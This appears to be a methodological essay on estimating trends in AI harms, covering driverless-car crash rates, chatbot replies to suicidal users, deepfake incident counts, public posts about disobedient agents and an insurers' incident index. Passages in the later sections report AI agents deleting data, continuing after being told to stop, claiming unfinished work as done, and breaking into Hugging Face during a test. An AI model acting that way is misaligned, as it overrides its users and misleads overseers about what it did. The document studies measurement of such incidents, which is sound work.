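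Calendar year is also a poor proxy for capability. Waymo may run several software versions in one year, and it chooses where to drive partly based on how well each version performs. If better software leads Waymo to enter harder areas, its crash rate could stay the same even though the new software would have crashed less on the old routes.

A cleaner test would run two versions on the same streets at the same time. If injury crashes continue at 0.68 per million miles, an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate would require about 70 million miles with each version, or roughly nine months of Waymo's current driving. Detecting a one-fifth reduction would take about 520 million miles with each, or five years. For serious injuries, detecting even a halving would take more than four billion miles with each.

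## Chatbots and self-harm: harm per conversation

Chatbots have no equivalent of California's mileage reports. Companies don't publish how many conversations people have with them about suicide or self-harm, or how many of those go badly, so a rate of harm per conversation has to be estimated from indirect evidence. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) estimate that harmful conversations in the United States increased between 2024 and 2025 but that harm per conversation fell by almost half.

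### Questions, evidence tiers and trajectories

Their method starts with a monitoring question in a fixed form: how many risk events occur in a given timeframe, among a given subject with a given opportunity for harm? Here the subject is conversations between US users and conversational AI systems, and the opportunity arises when a user seeks support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a conversation in which the system encourages these or fails to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year. Another analyst could count teenagers instead of conversations and get a different answer, but the fixed form makes that choice explicit.

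The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two periods and grades the evidence for each estimate from tier 1 to tier 4. The final classification is only as reliable as the weakest estimate. Tier 1 is a direct count from an authoritative source, tier 2 is a combination of partial sources, and tier 3 is a plausible range suggested by experts. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, the estimate is tier 4 and the analyst abstains.

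Even tier 1 evidence can mislead. Mengesha and colleagues also applied the method to driverless cars, where federal crash reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025 while crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. They report high confidence in the crash counts, but the narrower reporting rules of June 2025 probably explain part of the fall in the crash rate. They argue that biases cancel when comparing two periods, but this is true only if both periods are measured the same way.

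The directions of the two trends determine the class:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

A question is unclassifiable if the analyst cannot estimate one of the trends or distinguish it from no change. The paper's questions about cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition and deepfake investment scams are unclassifiable. Driverless cars and chatbots both qualify as mitigating. "Mitigating" describes only the rate, so the number of people harmed can still be growing.

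### Rebuilding the estimate

The chatbot estimate uses tier 2 evidence, mostly from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent.

To turn this into a number of conversations, Mengesha and colleagues needed the number of US users. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024, 300 million a year later and 850 million in December 2025. Around 18% of them were in the United States. To include users of competing chatbots, they divided by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main chatbots. This gives roughly 140 million × 0.18 / 0.75 ≈ 34 million US users for January 2024 and 243 million for December 2025.

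The paper assumes that 0.15% of these users had one relevant conversation each week. Its totals imply an average of about 51 million weekly users in 2024 and about 154 million in 2025. That gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 (51 million × 0.0015 × 52 weeks) and about 12 million in 2025.

The last step is to estimate the share of conversations in which the chatbot responds badly. Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's test results to infer the share of undesired replies for each default model: 60% for GPT-4o, 20% for the GPT-5 of August 2025 and 8% for the version released that October. OpenAI gave no figures for models before GPT-4o, so Mengesha and colleagues used 60% for all of 2024. The split of 2025 below assumes that the number of users grew steadily.

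| Period | Relevant conversations | Undesired share | Harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.0 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| January–July 2025 | 5.3 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
| August–September 2025 | 2.4 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October–December 2025 | 4.3 million | 8% | 0.3 million |
| All of 2025 | 12.0 million | 33% | 4.0 million |

Harmful conversations rose by a factor of 1.7 and relevant conversations by a factor of 3, so harm per conversation fell to about 55% of its 2024 level. This rate is the average undesired share, which fell from 60% to 33%. If the true prevalence of suicidal planning were 0.3% instead of 0.15%, both kinds of conversation would double in both years and the rate would be the same. Errors in user numbers therefore affect the estimated trend much less than they affect the totals.

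The timing of growth does affect harm per conversation. Usage was highest late in 2025, so the improved models handled a disproportionate share of the year's conversations. If usage had been constant all year, the average undesired share would have been 40%, and harm per conversation would have fallen only to 0.67.

The annual totals also obscure a decline in the second half of 2025. Under the same assumptions, harmful conversations peaked at roughly 600,000 a month in July 2025 and fell to about 130,000 by December, about the same as in January 2024, when there were a seventh as many users. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that growth in use outpaced the improvement in replies. This is true of the two years as a whole, but by the end of 2025 the improvement had offset the growth since January 2024. They acknowledge that their classifier cannot detect a rise and fall within a period.

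### Where the unclassifiable share comes from

Using the point estimates alone, the analyst would classify the question as mitigating. Because these estimates are uncertain, the analyst gives each of the four (harm and exposure in each year) an uncertainty factor u. A simulation then draws each quantity from a log-normal distribution whose median is the estimate, with 95% of draws between the estimate divided by u and the estimate multiplied by u. Mengesha and colleagues chose u = 2 for harm and u = 1.5 for exposure by judgement, so the 95% range for harm in 2025 is 2 to 8 million conversations.

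With H for harm, E for exposure and subscripts for the two years, each draw gives two trends:

exposure trend = log(E₂/E₁)

harm-per-exposure trend = log(H₂/H₁) − log(E₂/E₁)

A draw counts as unclassifiable if either trend lies between −0.05 and 0.05. Otherwise, the signs of the two trends determine its class. The paper reports weights of 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

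Based on the formulas in the paper's Appendix E, about 82% of the draws are mitigating, 14% are escalating and only 4% are too flat to classify. The unclassifiable weight is 31%, mostly because of a later adjustment. For each trend, the paper takes the absolute difference between the probabilities of a rise and a fall. This is almost 1 for exposure, and 0.823 − 0.135 = 0.688 for harm per conversation. Their product, about 0.69, is the total weight of the four trajectories, and the rest goes to unclassifiable.

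The adjustment has a sensible purpose. If a trend were positive in 51% of draws and negative in 49%, the unadjusted method would classify nearly all of them even though the trend was about equally likely to go either way. But when the exposure trend is certain, as it is here, the unclassifiable weight equals the share of flat draws plus twice the share of escalating draws. The 58.6% therefore understates the probability that harm per conversation fell, which is over 80% under the paper's own assumptions.

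One of those assumptions, that errors in harm and exposure are independent, is wrong. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the undesired share, so an error in exposure carries over to harm. Because the simulation draws the two independently, in about a tenth of the draws for 2024 harmful conversations outnumber all relevant conversations, which is impossible.

A better simulation would draw exposure and the undesired share independently and multiply them. If the overall uncertainty about harm stays the same, 91% of draws are mitigating, 6% escalating and 3% flat. After the paper's adjustment, the weights are about 80% mitigating, 15% unclassifiable and 5% escalating. Correcting the error makes the fall look more certain, provided the undesired shares are right.

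### One company's measurements

The same 60% applies to all of 2024 and to the first seven months of 2025, so harm per conversation could have risen only if the models introduced from August 2025 were, on average, worse than GPT-4o. Any conclusion about that depends on how OpenAI compared the models.

OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. It also counts a reply as undesired if it does not fully comply with company policy, which can include replies that neither encourage self-harm nor fail to discourage it. The totals of 2.4 and 4 million are therefore probably much too high. The trend could still be right if the models improved by the same proportion in ordinary conversations as in the tests.

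There is some evidence that they did between August and October 2025. OpenAI estimates that non-compliant replies about self-harm and suicide fell by 65% as it introduced the new version and other safeguards. Mengesha and colleagues estimate a fall of 60%, from 20% to 8%. OpenAI gives no comparable figure for the larger step, from GPT-4o to the August version. However, clinicians who compared 630 replies to difficult conversations for OpenAI found 52% fewer undesired replies from the October version than from GPT-4o. Going from 60% to 8% is a fall of 87%.

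The clinicians' figure makes the improvement much smaller. If the August version performed like GPT-4o, harm per conversation in 2025 was about 0.8 of its 2024 level. Combining the 52% with the 65% would imply that the August version was worse than GPT-4o and raise the result to about 0.9, though the two percentages come from different sets of conversations. With an estimate of 0.8, the paper's simulation would put about 70% of the weight on "unclassifiable". The clinicians agreed with each other on whether a reply was acceptable only 71–77% of the time.

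Applying ChatGPT's figures to every other chatbot adds another uncertain assumption. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes how the company Mpathic tested six models in 300 role plays about suicide, designed by 50 clinicians. Scores differed between models, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest. If competitors handled a third of conversations in 2025 and their undesired share stayed at 60%, harm per conversation would have fallen to 0.7 instead of 0.55. Platforms such as Character.AI are a particular concern because they are popular with teenagers and their characters tend to agree with the user. Most of the widely reported suicides involve teenagers, but the estimate treats all conversations alike.

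Newer disclosures are better evidence of the trend's direction than of its size. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI says its newer models followed its policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. OpenAI has also retired GPT-4o. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. This finding matters more because it comes from outside the company.

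Tests of the version for teenagers are less encouraging. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* compares answers to more than 4,000 prompts from before and after OpenAI introduced the version in August 2026, and reports that some protections got worse. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts newly linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI replies in The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* that linking can take hours and that much of the testing may have finished before it was complete. The testers say some accounts had been linked for long enough.

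None of these sources contains a newer estimate of how common suicidal conversations are. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still used the October 2025 figure of 0.15%, or 1.35 million people a week if ChatGPT has 900 million users. As of May 2026, Google had not published such a figure for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot.

### Capability and safeguards

Mengesha and colleagues say that a mitigating trend suggests existing safeguards are working, but it could equally mean that more capable models understand distressed users better. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, while the company was also working on targeted safety improvements. GPT-4o and GPT-5 therefore differ in both capability and safeguards, and no regression can separate the effects of the two from that comparison alone.

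The October update comes closer to a change in safeguards only. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions of the same model:

| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, self-harm intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Safe replies, self-harm instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Accuracy on short factual questions | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Greater capability is an unlikely explanation for the improvement in safety, because factual accuracy fell slightly, although one quiz is a narrow measure of capability. The improvement on self-harm intent is also uncertain, because both versions of GPT-5 scored 0.893 on that test in OpenAI's system card for the next model, GPT-5.1. That card still showed an improvement on self-harm instructions, from 0.858 to 0.943.

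Even if the October improvement came entirely from safeguards, it accounts for only a small part of the estimated fall in harm per conversation. Without the October update, the undesired share would have stayed at 20% for the rest of 2025, and harm per conversation would still have fallen to 0.63. Most of the fall comes from the change of model in August, when capability and safeguards changed together.

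The GPT-5.1 card also reports scores for two versions of GPT-5 that were available at the same time, the October default and a version that reasons at length before it answers. The reasoning version is generally more capable, but on conversations involving delusions, psychosis or mania it scored 0.466 and the default scored 0.944. Targeted training evidently mattered more than general capability there. On the two self-harm tests, the reasoning version scored 0.959 and 0.979, higher than the default on both. Greater capability may help models handle conversations about self-harm, or the two versions may have had different safety training.

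Some safeguards would not show up in any of these scores. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, who can receive a notification if the user may need support. Such a notification could prevent a death without changing any of the chatbot's replies, so it would not affect the rate of undesired replies.

### What the databases recorded

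Mengesha and colleagues also searched two incident databases to answer the same question. They used a language model to find matches in the AI Incident Database and inspected the entries in the OECD's database themselves. The last column shows the change in each count divided by the threefold growth in relevant conversations.

| Count | 2024 | 2025 | Change per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: matching entries | 2 | 12 | × 2 |
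| AI Incident Database: individual cases | 2 | 6 | × 1 |
| AI Incident Database: harms attributed to entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | × 1,700 to × 18,000 |
| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 | × 3.2 |
| OECD monitor: individual cases, duplicates removed | 1 | 3 | × 1 |

The large increase in attributed harms comes from two entries. Of the 12 matches in 2025, six concern individual people, three describe safety tests that produced bad replies, and three are composite reports, which discuss a general pattern instead of a single event. The language model estimates how many harms each entry represents, so a single composite report can add thousands.

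One of the two entries is about OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT could have harmed those users, but OpenAI did not say that it did, so their number belongs in the denominator. The database search added it to the numerator instead. The method treats such counts as a minimum for true harm, but they may exceed it when they include people who were only exposed to the risk. The error made little difference here because even 110,025 is far below 4 million.

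The main problem in the OECD's monitor is duplication. Its software groups articles within a four-day window, so a death, a lawsuit months later and a subsequent feature article can each become a separate incident. Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and composite reports, which reduced the 77 entries for 2025 to three cases.

They describe the database counts as consistent with their estimate because both show harm increasing. This is weak support, since their own procedure requires them to abstain when either year has fewer than three matches, and 2024 had two in the AI Incident Database. The counts also don't match the estimate for harm per conversation. Entry counts move in the opposite direction, and individual cases show no change.

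The individual cases are mostly deaths and injuries, which may not follow the same trend as undesired replies. They are also a tiny and uneven sample. NPR reports that Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025, had not told her family or therapist what she was telling ChatGPT. Her parents found out months later because a friend asked to look at her laptop.

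## Deepfakes and disobedient agents: the effect of public attention

The share of harms recorded in a database depends partly on public interest in AI at the time. After a widely reported deepfake, more victims recognise what has happened to them, more journalists follow up complaints, and more volunteers submit old cases. New models also attract public attention, so attention is a shared driver, like usage.

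Databases also generate attention. Abraham and colleagues recount that early in 2026, a post on the AI Incident Database's blog described deepfake-enabled fraud as "now a default business model". Four days later, The Guardian published an article whose headline treated the post as a study. Coverage can in turn produce new records. *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor, comes from a news story about another database's monthly total.

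### What an attention index removes

An analyst can measure attention by the volume of web searches, news stories or social media posts, and include it in the count regression as the variable M. Its coefficient, γ, estimates how much recorded harm rises with attention, and subtracting γM from the log of the count gives an adjusted series.

The difficulty is that harm also causes attention. Abraham and colleagues give the example of the Taylor Swift deepfake of January 2024, the kind of case that can raise worldwide attention by an order of magnitude. To see what this does to the adjustment, let H be actual harm, R recorded harm, and V the attention that comes from other causes, such as an election or a product launch. With exposure held constant, suppose that

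M = φ log H + V

log R = log H + δM

Here δ is the true effect of attention on reporting. If V is independent of harm, a regression of log R on M gives

γ = δ + φ × var(log H) / var(M)

The second term is positive whenever harm attracts attention, so γ overstates the effect of attention on reporting. Apart from noise due to V, the adjusted series contains only (1 − ρ) log H, where ρ is the share of the variance in attention that harm accounts for. When harm doubles, the adjusted series rises by only 41% if ρ is 0.5, and by 15% if ρ is 0.8.

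The unadjusted series errs in the other direction because it includes the extra reporting. When harm and attention both rise, the true increase in harm therefore lies between the two estimates, provided the model omits nothing else. Publishing both is more informative than publishing only the adjusted one. Analysts can also choose an attention index that the harm being measured barely affects. General interest in AI is probably a better index than searches for "deepfake", some of which come from people who want to make one.

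### Deepfake incidents since 2017

Abraham and colleagues applied an adjustment of this kind to 296 deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database, dated March 2017 to September 2025. For exposure they used the stars that users had given to eight open-source deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A star is a kind of bookmark. Each one loses half its weight every 24 months, to allow for tools going out of date. For attention they used Google Trends, which rates worldwide searches for "deepfake" from 0 to 100 relative to the busiest month. Their negative binomial regression is

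log(expected incidents) = α + β₁t + β₂t² + β₃ × attention + log(exposure)

where t is time, measured from the middle of the period.

An increase of one standard deviation in searches, about 24 points, is associated with 88% more incidents. The estimate is not statistically significant (p = 0.121), and its 95% interval runs from a 15% decrease to a fourfold increase. In months of peak interest, when searches are about 2.5 standard deviations above average, the model predicts nearly five times as many incidents as in an average month, but the interval runs from a one-third decrease to a 35-fold increase. The later steps of the analysis use the central estimate without accounting for this uncertainty.

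The lack of significance also depends on the researchers' choice of dispersion parameter, which sets how much scatter the model allows. A value of 0.5 fitted the data best, but they used 1.5 because lower values left the residuals too smooth for the next step, the search for breaks. With 1.5, the counts scatter only about half as much as the model predicts, so the standard errors are too large. Scaling them to the observed scatter would reduce the p-value for attention to about 0.025. The study therefore does not show that attention has no effect on deepfake reports.

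Reporting has clearly become faster. Before 2019, incidents often entered the record several years after they happened, but since 2021 the median delay has been one day.

GitHub stars are a weak measure of exposure. They measure interest among programmers, which partly reflects public attention, and they don't count people who use commercial apps or voice-cloning services. Abraham and colleagues also rescaled the index to run from 10 to 100. Multiplying an offset by a constant is harmless, but fitting it to this range fixes its total growth at tenfold, however much the number of stars grew. Recorded incidents grew from about 0.2 a month in the early years to 13.2 a month in 2025. If the use of deepfake tools grew a hundredfold, the missing factor of ten would appear in the time terms as rising risk. The study's suggestive evidence that risk is accelerating (p = 0.055 for the t² term) could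 be entirely due to this rescaling.

### The break in March 2022

To find out when deepfake risk changed, Abraham and colleagues calculated a monthly score for excess risk, the log of the ratio of actual to predicted incidents. They then applied an algorithm that splits a series into segments with different averages and penalizes each additional break, and it found three segments.

| Period | Incidents per month | Average score (standard deviations) |
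|---|---|---|
| March 2017 – June 2020 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| July 2020 – February 2022 | 0.3 | −0.83 |
| March 2022 – September 2025 | 6.5 | +0.43 |

They conclude that deepfake risk was dormant for five years, rose in March 2022 and has stayed high for the 43 months since. They say the adjustment revealed this earlier shift, since raw counts did not surge until 2023.

The score cannot support this reading. The prediction already includes a curve in time, which absorbs any smooth growth in harm per use, so the score doesn't show that growth. A flat score after March 2022 means that incidents stayed a roughly constant proportion above a rising curve. The score also averages zero over the whole period by construction, so a low spell anywhere forces a high one elsewhere. The first 40 months were almost exactly average, and only the 20 months from July 2020, which contain about six incidents, were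 low. At least three-quarters of the months before March 2022 had no incidents, and because the log of zero is undefined, their scores depend on the number substituted for zero.

In the sensitivity tests, later months score higher than earlier ones for dispersion values from 0.5 to 2.0, half-lives of 6, 12 and 24 months, and a wide range of penalties. The date of the break is much less stable. The classification into dormant and elevated periods is the same for any threshold between −0.05 and +0.43, but this is true by definition, since those are the averages of the first and third segments.

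| Version of the analysis | Start of the elevated period |
|---|---|
| Main result, 24-month half-life | March 2022 |
| Test of half-lives, 24 months | September 2021 |
| Test of half-lives, 6 or 12 months | February 2022 |
| Lower penalty, five segments | January 2023 |

The first two rows use the same half-life and penalty but differ by six months. In the five-segment version, the score from October 2021 to December 2022 is −0.05, the same as in the early years, and it jumps in January 2023, in line with the raw counts. That version also contradicts the claim that risk never came down again. Between February and September 2025, the score was back down to +0.05, even though incidents were at their highest, because the exposure index had risen so much.

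Abraham and colleagues link the March 2022 break to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion. However, both apparently came out only in mid-2023. If so, neither can explain a break in March 2022 or January 2023. Their stars would instead have raised the exposure index, which is the score's denominator, from 2023 onwards. This would have lowered the score and would help explain its return to average in 2025.

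Public attention is a serious alternative explanation for January 2023. Interest in generative AI was surging then, and Abraham and colleagues accept that no adjustment can fully separate an increase in deepfakes from an increase in people looking for them. They add that earlier misuse, scattered across underground forums, got little press coverage and is probably underrepresented, which would make misuse look rarer in the early years than it was.

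They also tested 22 laws, policies and other events by comparing the score in the three months before and after each. TikTok's policy update of August 2020 preceded a large fall (1.78 standard deviations, p = 0.002), which they take as evidence that action by platforms works. Facebook's December 2019 contest to improve deepfake detection preceded an equally large rise, which they attribute to greater discovery. At the rates of the time, the database would have gained only one or two incidents in each six-month window, so both results probably depend on whether a single incident fell before or after the date. The explanation for Facebook's contest is reasonable, but the evidence that attention caused the rise is no stronger than the evidence that TikTok's policy caused the fall.

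The data are too thin to project either. Three forecasting methods put the following year's average at 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month.

### Posts about disobedient agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, create a different reporting problem. When an agent ignores an instruction, usually only its user knows, and the incident is rarely newsworthy. The Loss of Control Observatory therefore searches X for posts in which users show an AI system deceiving them or acting against their wishes. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs the observatory with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

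*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method and the first five months of results, from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. The researchers' software collected 3.39 million posts that mentioned AI together with a term for misbehaviour or an expression of shock, and that included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of them. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, read the remaining 183,420, including the text in screenshots, and scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot in which misbehaviour is a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored 5 or higher and merged duplicates, which left 698 incidents.

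In a typical incident, an agent deleted data, carried on after its user told it to stop, or claimed to have done work it had not done. Most of the harm was minor or reversible. Three-quarters of the incidents scored 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9. The worst losses are the hardest to classify, because an agent that misunderstands an instruction can destroy as much data as one that disregards it. The count therefore measures documented disobedience, little of which involved severe harm.

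Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the growth in incidents with the growth in two kinds of post.

| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | × 4.9 |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | × 1.7 |
| Posts about AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | × 1.3 |

If people had simply complained more about AI, incidents should have grown about as fast as the posts. Classifier errors are also unlikely to explain the growth. Only about one screened post in 200 counts as credible evidence, so even a low error rate could produce many false incidents, and a test on 52 posts could not rule this out. But at a constant error rate, false incidents would have grown only 1.7-fold. If half of the first month's 65 incidents were false, genuine incidents would have risen about eightfold.

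The comparison can't rule out a change in what people post. Once developers know that researchers and journalists are interested in disobedient agents, they may attach a full transcript where they once would have written a one-line complaint. Recorded incidents would then rise faster than complaints even if agents behaved no worse. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

They also have no figure for how much people used agents. Relative to screened posts, incidents grew 2.9-fold. If those posts fairly measure reporting, disobedience per use stayed the same only if agent use also grew 2.9-fold in four months. That is possible, since the open-source agent framework OpenClaw appeared in November 2025 and several companies released models for agent work over the same months. Each release changed capability, and probably usage and attention too, so the overall count cannot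 show which of the three mattered.

### The rise in July 2026

The Observatory's next widely reported figure was a near-doubling of incidents in a single month, from 158 in June 2026 to 306 in July, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The total had reached 1,664 by 9 August. The headline assigns all of these to 2026, but the text gives no starting date, and the total may include the incidents from late 2025.

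A longer series makes July look less exceptional.

| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October – 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February – 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

The earlier peak was 10.5 a day, in March. July's count was slightly lower, and the record came only in the 30 days to 7 August. The count had halved between March and June, although developers had no reason to switch to less capable agents. Something other than capability growth must have caused that fall, such as lower usage, better safeguards or less interest in posting. The same factors could presumably have doubled the count in July.

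Attention did change greatly that month, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Профиль's *"Потеря контроля" над ИИ* (2026) dates the disclosure to 22 July and reports that about 700 agents took part. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* discusses the break-in alongside incidents that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute reported within a few weeks.

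The break-in is a nearly ideal shock for studying attention. It gave developers a reason to watch for disobedience and post about it, but it didn't change the agents they were using at work. It should also have added little to the count directly, because it happened in a test and the Observatory tries to exclude tests. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers posted most of this year's cases, and they are the people most likely to have followed the Hugging Face story.

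The published totals are too coarse to measure the effect. If the June rate continued until 21 July, the last ten days of July must have had about 195 incidents, or 19.5 a day, compared with about 10.6 a day in the first week of August. That pattern would fit a burst of attention that was already fading. But a steady climb from seven a day at the start of July to 14 a day on 7 August fits the same totals, and would suggest that growth began before the disclosure. Daily counts would distinguish between the two.

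Developers may also have adopted new models or run more agents in July. Press accounts of the July figures include no measure of usage and, unlike the data for the first five months, no count of other posts about AI. The totals show that more cases of disobedience became public, but not how much of the increase came from capability, usage or attention.

A breakdown by model would help. If posts about an older model that its developer had not changed also doubled after 22 July, capability growth could not explain that increase. Usage or attention would have to, and the model's traffic figures could show how much was due to usage. If only posts about newly released models increased, capability would be a more plausible cause, though new models also attract more users and closer scrutiny. Sorting incidents by the date they happened instead of the date they were posted would also show whether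 people had gone back to publicise old cases.

Conventional databases contain few of these incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of theirs in the AI Incident Database. That database added 148 incidents of all kinds between May and July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The Observatory counted more than twice that number in July alone.

### Internal logs and better detection

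The companies that run agents see far more incidents than X users do. Axios reported in September 2026 that AI laboratories had logged tens of thousands of agent incidents internally. Their definitions may be broader than the Observatory's, so dividing one total by the other would not give a reliable reporting rate, but the difference suggests that the public record includes only a very small share of cases.

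When only a small share of incidents becomes public, greater attention can change the trend substantially. If that share rises from 1% to 2% while the number of incidents stays the same, the public count doubles, yet 98% of incidents remain unseen. This effect is limited when detection is already good. A company that detects half of its incidents can at most double its count through better monitoring, so if its logged count rises tenfold, incidents must have risen at least fivefold.

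Internal logs can show the same false trend as press coverage when monitoring improves. A company that installs a better detector will log more incidents even if its agents behave as before, and one that doubles the size of its safety team may too. But companies can correct for this in ways that outsiders can't. They can run the new detector on stored records from earlier months, so that the same standard applies to the whole series. They also know how many tasks their agents performed and which model performed each, so they could calculate incidents per task and compare two models in the same week.

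If the old records no longer exist, researchers can use a second source of reports to estimate how many incidents the detector missed. Suppose that in one year a detector flags 10,000 incidents and users separately report 500, of which the detector also flagged 400. This suggests that the detector finds 80% of incidents, so about 12,500 occurred. The next year, an improved detector flags 19,000 incidents, including 95% of those that users report, which implies a total of 20,000. Flagged incidents rose by 90%, but the estimated total rose by only 60%.

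This method assumes that the two sources find incidents independently. But users and detectors are both more likely to notice a deleted database than a false statement in a progress report. This makes the overlap too large and both estimated totals too low. The growth estimate can still be right if the bias stays the same, but not if agents become better at concealing what they do.

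## The insurers' index: fewer incidents per use, larger losses

An insurer that covers AI agents needs to know how often they cause losses and how large the losses can be. Developers' internal logs would help, but outsiders rarely see them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) uses public data instead and concludes that AI incidents have become rarer relative to use, while the largest losses are growing.

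The calculations come from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works. Fortune (2025) reports that the company raised $15 million from investors including a cofounder of Anthropic to build insurance, audits and certification for AI agents. Both conclusions suit AIUC's business, because falling incident rates make agents look insurable and growing losses give customers a reason to buy cover. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, some people in the industry consider the warnings overblown and part of a push to sell AI insurance. The co-authors include employees of insurers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI, though they do not necessarily endorse every claim. The appendix states the weaknesses of the data plainly and gives enough detail to check much of the work.

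### Building the two indices

From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew 3.77-fold and the usage index 19.26-fold, or roughly 100% and 350% a year. Incidents per use therefore fell by about 80%, to 3.77/19.26 ≈ 0.20 of their 2023 level.

| Incident index | Usage index |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Database entries that involve generative or frontier AI | Monthly users of Google's Gemini |
| OpenAI's disclosures: notices and moderation actions under EU law, child-safety reports in the US | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
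| Anthropic's disclosures: banned accounts, child-safety reports in the US | Daily messages to ChatGPT, from 2024 |
| Lawsuits over generative or frontier AI, mostly in the US | Tokens, the units of text and other data that models process |
| | Business spending on access to models, counted twice |

AIUC divides each series by its own 2023 value and averages the results. The effect on the index is therefore the same if banned accounts double as if lawsuits double, although the two differ greatly in number and seriousness. The index has no natural unit, so it can show whether incidents grew faster than usage but not how many occur per million conversations.

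Business spending counts twice because the other four usage series mostly reflect consumers. AIUC also made a few corrections by hand, such as leaving out OpenAI's bulk removal of shared chat links in 2024, which made up over 80% of the company's own moderation actions that year. The exclusion is sensible because OpenAI was withdrawing a feature, but the removal shows how much one administrative decision can affect such data.

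### Leaving series out

AIUC tested the result by recalculating the indices without each series in turn, and then without each pair. Incidents per use fell in 44 of the 45 versions.

| Version | Incidents in 2025 (2023 = 1) | Usage in 2025 (2023 = 1) | Incidents per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| All series | 3.77 | 19.26 | 0.20 |
| Without OpenAI's disclosures | 2.54 | 19.26 | 0.13 |
| Without the AI Incident Database | 5.94 | 19.26 | 0.31 |
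| Without ChatGPT users | 3.77 | 33.58 | 0.11 |
| Without Gemini users | 3.77 | 15.13 | 0.25 |
| Without the AI Incident Database and lawsuits | 145.8 | 19.26 | 7.6 |

The exception is the last row, which uses only the two companies' disclosures. Trout and colleagues attribute its enormous increase partly to how little data those disclosures contain for 2023. This is reasonable, but all 44 versions that show a decline include press reports, lawsuits or both. The test therefore can't detect a bias that those two series share, such as only a small and shrinking share of harms becoming public.

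Some of these figures also do not fit the stated method. If two of four equally weighted series average 145.8, the average of all four must be at least 72.9, but the index is 3.77. Removing one of the four series can raise the average by at most a third, to 5.03, but the appendix gives 5.94. The appendix must leave out a step in the calculation, probably one that handles the missing years. The overall result may depend on that step, since an incident index of 72.9 would mean that incidents had grown faster than usage.

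The press and lawsuit series are easier to interpret because their data are complete. Per unit of business spending, which grew 25-fold, entries in the AI Incident Database fell to 8.7% of their 2023 level and lawsuits to 12.1%. The number of entries therefore grew about 2.2-fold and the number of lawsuits about threefold, far less than the usage index, which grew 19-fold.

By contrast, OpenAI's disclosures show that moderation per message fell by only 12% between 2024 and 2025, as its moderation series grew 5.1-fold and messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold. This is the only comparison in the appendix whose numerator and denominator come from the same provider.

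### Reporting and detection

The two results may differ because the biases run in opposite directions. Trout and colleagues expect press attention to increase the number of database entries, but they suspect that underreporting has a stronger effect and grows as AI failures become routine. A fivefold fall in the share of harms that become public would explain the whole decline in the index. A fall of that size is plausible when usage grows 19-fold and the database still depends on journalists and volunteers.

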